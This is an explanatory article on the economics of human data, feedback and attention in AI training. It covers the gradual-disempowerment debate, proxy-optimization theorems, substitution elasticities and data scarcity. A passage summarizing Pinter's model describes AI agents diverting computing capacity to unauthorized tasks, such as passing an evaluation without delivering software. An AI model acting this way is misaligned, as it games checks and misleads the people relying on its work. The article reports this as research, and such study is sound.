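# Human data, feedback and attention as inputs to AI: their value, their price and whether they protect people

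## What people supply to AI, and why it might protect them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) need chips, electricity and engineers. They also need human data (text and recordings), feedback (judgments of AI output) and attention (time spent using products), which a much wider public supplies, often without knowing it. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much each input is worth, how far machines can replace it, and who should earn from it. There is also a more speculative debate about whether these inputs protect people. If an AI system, or an institution that runs on AI, needs something from people, it may have a reason to see that they do well.

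### Human data, feedback and attention

Human data means text, images, recordings and worked tasks that people have made and developers use to train or test AI. For example, a programmer might answer a stranger's question about a database error on a public forum. Years later, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, may collect that answer for a training set.

Feedback is a judgment of an AI output, such as a rating, a comparison or a correction, that developers use to train the system. A chatbot user gives feedback by clicking the thumbs-down under a wrong answer, and a contractor gives it by picking the better of two answers for an hourly wage.

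Attention is the time and focus people give to a product. It earns revenue and leaves records a system can learn from. When a commuter watches short videos for forty minutes, the platform sells advertising shown during that time, and its recommendation software logs which clips kept the commuter watching and which were skipped.

A single act can supply more than one kind of input to AI. A person who asks a chatbot for help gives it attention. The conversation becomes human data if the company keeps it for training, and a follow-up message pointing out a mistake is feedback.

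The inputs enter at different points in the making of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots:

| Stage | What developers do | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection | Human data: web pages, books, computer code |
| Later training | Train the model to follow instructions, answer well and finish tasks | Human data in the form of worked examples; feedback in the form of ratings and comparisons |
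| Testing | Measure what the model can do and look for false or dangerous behavior | Human data in the form of test questions and reference answers; feedback from expert graders |
| Public use | Run the model as a product | Attention; feedback through buttons and corrections; conversations that may return to training as human data |

At several of these stages, a machine can already do the person's job. Developers can generate training text with another model or score an answer with an automatic check. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, draws on both people and machines. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 (the technical report that accompanies a release) describes a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning training material generated by other models. The card also has a section on crowd workers. For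 another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) also lists data from users who press the thumbs or feedback buttons or otherwise choose to let the company use their data.

### Optimizers and what they need from people

An optimizer is any system, whether an AI or an institution, that selects actions because they advance a given objective. A recommendation program that picks clips because they increase viewing time is an optimizer, and so is a firm that cuts costs because that increases profit. The term doesn't imply a mind. How an optimizer treats people follows from its objective and what people contribute to it.

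Most objectives that an optimizer can pursue in practice are proxy objectives, measurable goals that capture only part of what people want. For example, viewing time is a proxy for enjoyment, but it can include hours when a viewer stayed up late and regretted it. The rate of thumbs-up clicks is a proxy for helpfulness, though users may click thumbs-up on a wrong answer because it pleased them.

In economics, a complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input grows. If a company doubles its computing power and can now train on much harder problems, a mathematician who writes hard problems becomes more valuable to it. A substitute is an input that can take the place of another, as when a model grades answers that a paid rater used to grade. A person whose work is a complement can later be replaced. A doctor who grades medical answers complements computing power as long as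 models grade badly, but the doctor's grades are also good material for teaching a model to grade, and that model could then take the doctor's place.

### The argument from dependence

The hope that people's data, feedback and attention will protect them comes from an older argument about labor. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can withhold what these institutions need by striking, emigrating, dodging taxes or not buying. This gives institutions a reason to educate people, keep them healthy and listen to them, even when the people in charge feel no particular goodwill. AI that replaces labor takes away people's power to refuse and weakens institutions' reason to treat them well.

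The best-known version of this argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). Kulveit and colleagues published a version later that year as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They distinguish two ways in which people keep large systems such as the economy, culture and the state in line with human interests. People exercise explicit control through votes and consumer choice, and they have implicit control because these systems cannot run without human participation. They argue that implicit control has mattered more than people realize, and that AI weakens both kinds.

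This can happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do more cheaply falls behind rivals that replace them, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. The loss of human influence in one domain then spreads to others. Companies that earn more by replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping opinion, which makes further replacement easier. The paper's analogy for that step is the tobacco industry's influence on politics and culture, as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* noted.

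The closest historical test is the rentier state, which lives off oil or another resource instead of taxing its citizens' work. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* relies heavily on this comparison. Resource-rich states tend to do worse than economically diverse ones at raising ordinary people's living standards, and Drago expects institutions that earn their revenue from labor-replacing AI to face the same incentives with much higher stakes. The comparison is good but loose. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and Norwegians have done very well. Institutions that predate resource wealth can apparently survive it, though Norway never stopped needing its people's work.

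Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence over the economy shrinks, though their living standards may hold up or even rise. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to secure what they need. They argue that the first could lead to the second, because human flourishing takes a great deal of the world's resources and a largely automated economy would have other uses for them. This is a scenario, and EconoTimes observed that the paper gives neither a probability nor a timetable.

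### Replies to the argument

Much of the disagreement turns on the gap between the relative and the absolute case, and the economics of it is simple enough to work through. Labor income is total output multiplied by labor's share of output, so the share can fall while the income holds. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, starts from an economy that grows 2 percent a year without AI and pays 60 percent of its output to labor. If AI lifts growth to 5 percent, the economy after ten years is about 34 percent larger than it would have been, and the share at which workers as a group break even is

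60% × (1.02 / 1.05)¹⁰ ≈ 45%.

At 10 percent growth, workers break even in aggregate if labor's share of output is 28 percent. Even if the share dropped to 22.9 percent, a transfer of 5.3 percent of output would make up their aggregate loss. Compensating workers would be harder if labor's share collapsed while growth stayed ordinary, because there would be little new output to draw on.

Anthropic economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. On the extreme path, output ends up about 32 percent higher than without AI and labor's share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, which leaves total labor income almost exactly where it would have been. Tabarrok (2026) highlighted this result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. But unemployment on the same path reaches nearly 12 percent, white-collar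 employment drops by more than a fifth, and income shifts from workers to investors in every scenario, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Workers as a group would therefore experience relative disempowerment without absolute loss, though many individual workers would be worse off in absolute terms.

In the longer term, the answer depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, traces the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* back to an economic model with two outcomes. If there is a limit to how complex useful tasks can get, machines eventually do all of them and the human share of wages collapses, but if tasks can keep getting more complex, people keep their share, at least for a while. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that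 labor income can survive even as the fraction of tasks that require a human shrinks toward zero, provided that AI makes the remaining human work more productive, or capital builds up around that work, fast enough to outpace the decline.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long critical response to the paper, grants that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition among easily copied machines may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remains. On this view, power would likely become extremely concentrated among a few people, but humanity as a whole would still be in charge. The response rates the disempowerment of everyone as about ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI,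 meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Defenders of the paper answer that ownership is weaker protection than it looks. A worker who loses a lifetime's savings can go back to work, but in a world without wages everyone would be like a pensioner, with no way to earn back what they lost. Legal owners can also lose control of what they own. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the King's name, but the King does not decide how the government spends it. For most people, the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a household with almost no capital has lost its bargaining power whether machines or a few hundred shareholders end up in charge.

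The remaining possible source of protection is politics. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that governments already have the tools they need, because taxes, universal benefits and social ownership of capital work the same way whatever causes joblessness. Rich countries already support large numbers of children, retirees and carers who have no job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, similarly treats the remedy for lost influence as political, since people keep the power to vote and to regulate. Both replies show that people can be protected without relying on their labor, but not that governments would keep protecting them once revenue came from somewhere other than working voters, which is the point disputed in the dependence argument.

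Matthew Barnett (2025), commenting on the paper's announcement, questioned whether a relative decline in human influence is bad. He gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence in the industrial revolution, a loss few people now regret. The example only partly supports his case, because the aristocracy lost its power to other humans.

Current evidence settles little of this. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and a coauthor of the scenarios paper, wrote in mid-2026 that AI had not significantly affected the US labor market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and workers in the jobs most exposed to automation by Claude had fared no worse than others. But Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, notes that labor's share of income was falling rapidly before the AI boom. He expects the boom to speed up the fall because data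 centers absorb enormous investment and employ very few people.

### What people could still withhold

If the dependence argument is right about labor, the most obvious things companies might still need from people are their data, feedback and attention. A company that has no use for a person's work may still want to know what that person prefers, whether an answer helped, and which product the person will look at next. Some of this is still labor, such as annotation work (the paid labeling, writing and rating of material for AI), which machines can take over like any other job. But a preference belongs to the person who has it, and an advertiser gains nothing by showing a product to a machine that will never buy it.

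Whether any of this protects people depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not bring a yes to the others.

Whether these inputs stay valuable as AI improves depends on whether they remain complements to computing power or good substitutes for them appear. The answer may well differ between an old web page, an expert's grade and a shopper's taste.

The people who supply these inputs do not always receive their value. A programmer who answers questions on a forum helps create an archive that the forum's owner can license to companies, but the programmer earns nothing. Withholding work is also harder for the programmer than it was for a factory worker. A strike stops production at once, but a programmer who stops posting cannot take back answers that a crawler copied years ago.

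An optimizer that needs inputs from people has a reason to keep those inputs coming, but it has a reason to care how people live only as far as the supply depends on it. A company whose expert graders make mistakes when they are exhausted has some reason to let them rest, but a video platform whose viewers scroll longer when they are lonely has no such reason to reduce their loneliness. Being needed has guaranteed people very little in the past. Caribbean sugar plantations depended on enslaved people for nearly everything they produced, yet their owners worked many of them to death.

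## When maximizing output protects people: a worked model

An optimizer with limited resources has to divide them between people and everything else it can use. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this choice and shows that people can end up with the bare minimum. That result depends on an assumption about costs. Changing the assumption shows when an optimizer that places no value on people will still give them resources, and how much.

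### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes that people value, such as health, free time or the variety of what they read. Each attribute is a number, and higher is better. A function U turns the list into true utility, a single score for how good the state is for people. The optimizer instead maximizes a proxy objective that counts only J of the L attributes. Designers leave attributes out because nobody can list everything people care about and some of it is hard to measure.

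Resources limit what the optimizer can achieve. A cost function C assigns a number to every state, and a state is feasible only if that number is zero or less. C rises when any attribute rises, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

By Theorem 1, if the proxy rises with every attribute it counts and the optimizer settles on a final state, then every uncounted attribute in that state is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the final state left free time, which the proxy does not count, above its lower bound. The optimizer could cut free time slightly without changing the proxy. The cut would free resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does count. The proxy score would then be higher than in the supposed final state, so that state could not have been final.

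Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (a), engagement quality (q), content diversity (d) and community well-being (w), and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have finite attention and the screen has finite space, which the model represents as

a² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100.

The squares make an attribute harder to raise the higher it already is. They satisfy the assumption about C only for values from zero upward, so all four attributes have a lower bound of zero. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

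People would do best with 5 of everything, which uses the whole budget (4 × 25) and gives a true utility of 20. The proxy is highest when a and q are each √50, about 7.07, and nothing is left for d and w. True utility is then about 14.1. On the way there, the exchange gets steadily worse:

| Ad revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
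| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy score meant losing two points of diversity and well-being. An optimizer that stopped at 12 would have done almost no damage.

### How much harm follows

Theorem 1 alone does not show that maximizing a proxy hurts anyone, because the effect depends on the true utility people start with. Suppose the recommender starts as a chronological feed with a = 2, q = 4, d = 6 and w = 6, for a true utility of 18. Maximizing the proxy lowers true utility to 14.1. A feed that started at 10 would also end at 14.1, so its users would be better off.

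Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of states that meet the cost constraint and are worth at least u to people must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then either breaks the constraint or takes utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any proxy that omits at least one attribute, any omitted attribute and any u, a low enough lower bound on that attribute guarantees that optimization eventually takes true utility down to u or below. The harm therefore depends on trade-offs that eventually make people worse off, and on at least one omitted attribute that can fall very low.

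*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, shows how much the outcome depends on the lower bounds. Suppose people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If neither can fall below zero, the optimizer ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, against an attainable total of 6.64. People who began with 2 of each are slightly better off. But if beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would give up ten more points of beauty to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the total would drop to about −5.7.

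Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though a proxy can do harm in a world with such a limit. Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some uncounted attribute starts above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. The chronological feed meets this condition because, with well-being at zero, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3, which is less than the starting total of 18. The platform's users will therefore end up worse off if the optimizer runs to the end. This test is more useful than Theorem 2 because it depends on what people have now rather than on how far they could fall in principle.

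Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can avoid the loss by repeatedly revising the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility it adds per unit of resources in the current state. In the chronological feed, ad revenue and engagement quality start low and so have the highest sensitivity, which makes the designers' proxy the right one at first, and true utility rises. Once diversity and well-being become scarce, people need to switch the proxy to those attributes. Repeated switching keeps raising true utility as long as the optimizer wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time and leaves them able to do so. Neth replies that finding the most sensitive attributes requires measuring all of them, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

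### Proxies that count everything

A natural remedy is to include people's well-being in the objective. Neth points out that the original model is of little help here, because it covers only proxies that omit attributes, which Neth calls subset proxies. A proxy can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. For instance, a government that cares about health and income in some unknown proportion might add them up.

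Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their "tradeoff proxies" rise with every attribute people value, and differ from true utility only in the rates at which they trade one attribute for another. Maximizing such a proxy always leads to a state on the Pareto frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another. But some points on the frontier may be very bad for people. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, a tradeoff proxy can hold people at or below a given level of utility if and only if some point on the frontier is that bad. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and its proxy counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The state that maximizes this proxy can sacrifice satisfaction completely.

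The recommender is a sharper example. A proxy equal to the square of ad revenue plus half the square of each of the other three attributes rises with all four. But each unit of the budget adds twice as much to the proxy when it goes to ad revenue, so the optimizer puts the whole budget there and ends at a = 10 with the rest at zero. True utility is then 10, which is worse than the 14.1 from a proxy that ignored diversity and well-being.

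No tradeoff proxy can do worse than ten in this example, because no point on the frontier has lower true utility. Cross and colleagues show that such a proxy can lead to the very worst feasible state only if that state is neither better nor worse than any other in all respects at once. They describe feasible sets with such a point as possible but not very natural. Milder mistakes can reduce true utility only slightly. If the proxy is a plain sum that gives diversity and well-being half the weight they deserve, true utility is about 19, close to the best attainable.

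Cross and colleagues prove that dangerous proxies exist, but they say explicitly that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one. The same limit applies to their result on proxies that agree with people almost everywhere. In their railway example, a controller sets two switches for two trains. Its values match people's in three of the four possible settings, but it assigns the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Testing one setting at random would catch the error only a quarter of the time, whereas a capable optimizer would choose that setting. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about fixed objectives that score outcomes, once the agent pursuing them is capable enough.

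### When spending on people raises output

Theorem 1 assumes that cutting free time always frees resources. Under this assumption, whatever people get is lost to the proxy, and they contribute nothing to it. But the company with exhausted graders makes its product worse when it cuts their rest.

Suppose that users of the recommender leave if it makes them miserable, so that raising well-being to a level of 2 frees room in the constraint instead of using it up. (w − 2)² then replaces w² in the constraint. The optimizer still drives diversity to zero, but it stops cutting well-being at 2, since any further cut would use up room. True utility ends at 16.1 instead of 14.1. The best attainable state for people now has a well-being of 7, but this doesn't affect where the optimizer stops, which depends only on the proxy and the constraint.

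How high that level is depends on how much people contribute, which a model of production can make explicit. Suppose an AI company has 100 units of resources. It spends m on computing and x on having people grade its system's answers, and its output is

m^0.9 × x^0.1.

The company maximizes output and gives no weight to its graders' interests, but it still spends 10 units on them because moving a unit in either direction between computing and grading would lower output. Output would fall from about 72 to 63 if the company spent 1 unit on grading, and to about 70 if it spent 20. Unlike in Theorem 1, spending on people stays well above its lower bound of zero.

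### A machine that can also grade

Now suppose the company can buy machine grading as well. It spends h on people and k on machines, and a unit spent on machines buys e times as much grading as a unit spent on people. (Here e is an ordinary number that can grow as AI improves.) The amount of grading that goes into the output formula becomes

x = (½·h^ρ + ½·(e·k)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution. It measures how strongly a buyer shifts between two inputs when their relative price changes. If machine grading becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human grading, the ratio of machine to human grading that the company uses rises by about σ percent. Each unit of machine grading also costs 1 percent less, so the ratio of spending rises by about σ − 1 percent. With equal weights on the two kinds of grading, the company therefore spends e^(σ−1)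 units on machines for every unit it spends on people. The grading budget is still 10, and people receive

10 / (1 + e^(σ−1)).

| | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 3 | e = 10 | e = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| σ = 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| σ = 3 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Perfect substitutes | 10 | any split | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on σ, the same improvement in machines can bring people nearly the whole budget or almost none of it. When σ is 3, every fall in the price of machine grading causes a more than proportional shift toward machines, so spending on people falls sharply. At e = 10 people receive a tenth of a unit, and their share approaches zero as e grows. Theorem 1 would have implied a share of zero from the start.

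When σ is 0.5, the shift in use toward machine grading is smaller than the fall in its price, so the company spends less on machines and the savings go to people. Suppose every medical answer needs a machine to check its arithmetic and a doctor to judge whether the advice suits the patient. If the machine's check becomes a hundred times cheaper, that part of the bill nearly disappears, and almost all of the grading budget pays for doctors. Acemoglu (2017), in *Economic Growth Lecture12*, explains that when σ is below 1, making one input more productive raises demand for the other input by more than demand for itself. The doctors lose this advantage if a machine also learns to judge suitability, because it is then a close substitute for them and σ is no longer low.

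In the extreme case, σ is infinite and people and machines are perfect substitutes, so only the cost of a grade matters, not who or what produces it. The whole budget goes to people when e is below 1 and to machines when e is above 1, even if machines are only 1 percent better per unit of spending. People could then keep the work only by accepting less for it, which at e = 10 means a tenth of the old price. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds the same pattern for a whole economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages there move toward the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and labor's share of income moves toward zero.

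With σ = 3 and e = 10, people receive about 0.1 percent of the company's resources, down from 5 percent at e = 1. Growth can make up for a shrinking share, as it does in Tabarrok's arithmetic, but here the company would need roughly 50 times the resources for people to receive as much as before. That would take generations of ordinary growth.

These figures are all amounts spent on people, which may or may not make their lives better. The company could spend its 9.1 units on wages and rest, or on monitoring that keeps tired graders at their desks, and the formula would give the same result. Its budget for grading is 10, so it never spends more than that on people, however productive the machines become and whatever the graders need.

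### How stable the protection is

The fixed budget of 10 comes from the output formula, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. It has an elasticity of 1 between computing and grading, so each keeps a constant share of spending. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, combines its inputs in the same way, with a fixed share for physical capital and the rest for an adjustable mix of AI and workers. Fixing the share is convenient because it isolates the competition between people and machines, but there is no strong reason why grading should keep exactly a tenth of an AI company's budget.

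If computing were a worse substitute for grading than the formula assumes, and improved faster than grading did, grading would take a growing share of the budget. It would become what Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls a weak link, a task that holds back everything that depends on it. In Jones's example, computers invert matrices very quickly while people decide which matrix to invert. People benefit from a weak link only while they are the ones doing the task. Once machines can grade well, a larger grading budget will be spent on machines.

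Complementarity can also work through market prices to restrain an AI system with a faulty objective. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values both its firm's profit and a proxy score that it can raise by diverting capacity to an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without delivering the software. When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. This hardly protects workers, since the restraint works by cutting their pay.

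The restraint is also fragile. In Pinter's model, diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide loss that cuts profits but not the agents' proxy scores. As that risk grows, useful work becomes less attractive to the agents, and the economy can settle into a state with high diversion and low consumption. When Pinter adds a second sector, expanding AI in one sector can discourage diversion in the other by making the other's product scarcer and more expensive. That effect disappears when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

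The result therefore depends almost entirely on σ, which is hard to measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for research computing and researchers' labor. When computing is measured as the amount of computing power, σ is 2.58, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes. When it is measured as the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which become more expensive as models grow, the estimate is −0.10. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero and makes the two close to perfect complements. In the grading example with e = 10, people would receive about a quarter of a unit if σ were 2.58 and 9.1 units if it were zero.

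Those estimates are for researchers, and a grader's work may be easier or harder to replace. Anyone who forecasts that demand for annotation will last is assuming that σ is below 1 for that work, or that e will rise slowly. A company can also raise σ by training a model on its graders' judgments.

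## Data people have made, and what can replace it

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons, often years before anyone thought of training a machine on it. Whether AI companies will keep needing people to write depends on how much models gain from more text and on what else could replace human writing.

### How text becomes ability

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four English words make about five tokens. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a passage from the tokens before it. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that produce its predictions, to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns much more than grammar. It learns facts by predicting how sentences like "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi" end, and some arithmetic by predicting the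 results of worked sums. Developers track progress by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text not used in training.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, fits a formula to the losses of many training runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model is trained on. The other letters on the right are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third for too little text.

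The exponent β sets how fast the returns to text diminish. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) gives a loose range of 0.3 to 0.5 for such exponents. At 0.3, each tenfold increase in text halves the third term, so going from 1 trillion tokens to 10 trillion halves it once, and halving it again takes another 90 trillion. The value of a single page falls faster. At 10 trillion tokens, one more page lowers the loss about a twentieth as much as at 1 trillion.

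Later checks have changed some of the constants but not the practical advice, which is to grow the model and the text together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that some of the original constants differed significantly from its own, while *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the guidance robust. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the best amount of text rises with the square root of computing power, and a developer with four times the computing power needs twice the text.

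In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text. They found that when text is scarce, the same amount of extra text lowers the loss more for a larger model, whereas the formula assumes an equal reduction at every size. This makes fresh text a complement to computing power, because a company that can afford a bigger model gains more from each additional page. The largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the models that companies sell.

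### One copy can train any number of models

Data is nonrival, which means that one party's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A single guide to repairing a gearbox can train ten thousand models, each of which can answer questions from millions of drivers. The company with human graders had to keep paying for their time, but a company with a copy of the guide has no reason to care whether the mechanic who wrote it is still in business, unless the mechanic has something new to say.

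Some data does get used up. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this emergent rivalry, and their examples include aging datasets and leaked tests. Once a test's answers appear in training text, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill, and somebody has to write new questions. They also describe a problem for data sellers. Buyers need to examine a dataset to judge it, but they can then copy it.

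Oderinwale and Kazlauskas want economists to treat data as an input in its own right. They write output as

Y = f(K, L, D, A),

where K is capital, including computers, L is labor, D is data and A is technology. They deliberately leave the form of f open, and set out four problems for research. Economists need a way to value data whose worth depends on what the buyer already holds, and rules of ownership that allow sharing without destroying privacy or creating monopolies. They also need estimates of what data adds to production, and markets suited to goods that are worth more in combination.

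Estimates of how easily computing power or labor can replace data matter most for the people who supply it. This ease of substitution is the elasticity σ from the grading example, and nobody has measured it for data as a whole. Measuring it well would take records of what each company trained on, how its models performed and what they earned. Companies do not publish these records, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the datasets behind several of their largest models. Most public evidence on substitution therefore comes from training experiments far smaller than commercial ones.

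### When public text runs out

The stock of text is everything that exists at a given moment, and the flow is what people add each year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the stock on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, at about 510 trillion tokens. The 95 percent interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

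People uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, but much of it sits on closed platforms and in messaging apps. The study assumes that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, whereas training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. People also write a smaller share of new online text than they used to. According to an analysis by the firm Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

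Epoch's forecasts of when training would use up the stock have moved around:

| Year of forecast | Text counted | Projected exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text | Mid-2024 (90 percent interval: 2023 to 2025) |
| 2022 | Low-quality text | 2032 (90 percent interval: 2028 to 2039) |
| 2024 | Usable public text | 2028 (likely range: 2026 to 2032) |
| 2025 | Public text | Possibly before 2027 |

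The first row comes from Epoch's original estimates, which treated books, encyclopedias and similar sources as a separate and much smaller stock. Developers then learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough that they could train better models on them than on curated collections. They also began to train on the same text several times, as PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* reported when the revised forecast appeared. Villalobos and colleagues therefore dropped the split between high and low quality and assumed that between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to use.

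The latest of these forecasts, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, is more pessimistic about the supply of text but more optimistic about data overall. It puts the growth of training datasets at 2.7-fold a year. It suggests that images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, whereas the 2024 study concluded that the supply of images and video was too small to prevent a shortage. At 2.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase would last a little over two years, and it would help only if training on video improves the abilities that customers pay for. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the shortage as already here, because the largest training runs have more computing power than they can put to use on the available unique, high-quality web text.

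Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding all the text on closed platforms and in private messages would postpone the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, and they call training on such text a grave violation of privacy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas repeat an estimate that AI models have used less than 0.01 percent of the world's data, which makes the shortage seem less real than it is.

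Companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, about as many as five million of those typists would produce.

### Repeating and rewriting the same text

The cheapest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on a dataset up to four times gives almost the same quality as training on the same amount of fresh text, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still starts from this result. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model trained on 400 billion unique tokens and one trained twice on 200 billion tokens came out nearly identical.

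The gains then shrink and eventually reverse. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how continued training can push the loss on unseen text back up. By then the model is memorizing particular pages instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones.

Better training methods delay the reversal. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computing power. They raised weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero and discourages memorizing, to as much as 30 times the usual level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. Xu and colleagues then found that hiding random words during training helped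 about as much as another 1.3-fold increase in text.

Nobody knows how much of this saving would carry over to commercial scale. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion tokens, and describes its projection for 10 trillion tokens as illustrative. Even if the whole fivefold saving carried over, datasets growing 2.7-fold a year would offset it in about twenty months.

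A developer can also have a model rewrite human text and train the next model on the result. Meta's researchers trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web pages. But models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. Models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text did notably worse on many kinds of test material.

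In that experiment, a mix of rephrased and human text beat either one alone, so the two are not perfect substitutes, and human text still contributes something that rephrased text does not. *AI Index Report 2026* similarly finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining, though it reports good results from synthetic data in later training.

Synthetic text can also add reasoning that the original left out. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) trained two models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of documents. One made four passes through the documents, while the other made a single pass with model-written step-by-step explanations added, so that both processed 40 billion tokens. The first model's scores flattened out while the second's kept rising, most clearly in mathematics. The explanations still depended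 on documents that people had written.

### Model collapse

Synthetic data can also damage the models that learn from it. In the experiment that made the term "model collapse" famous, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. The text became more uniform and less realistic with each generation. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original articles in every round.

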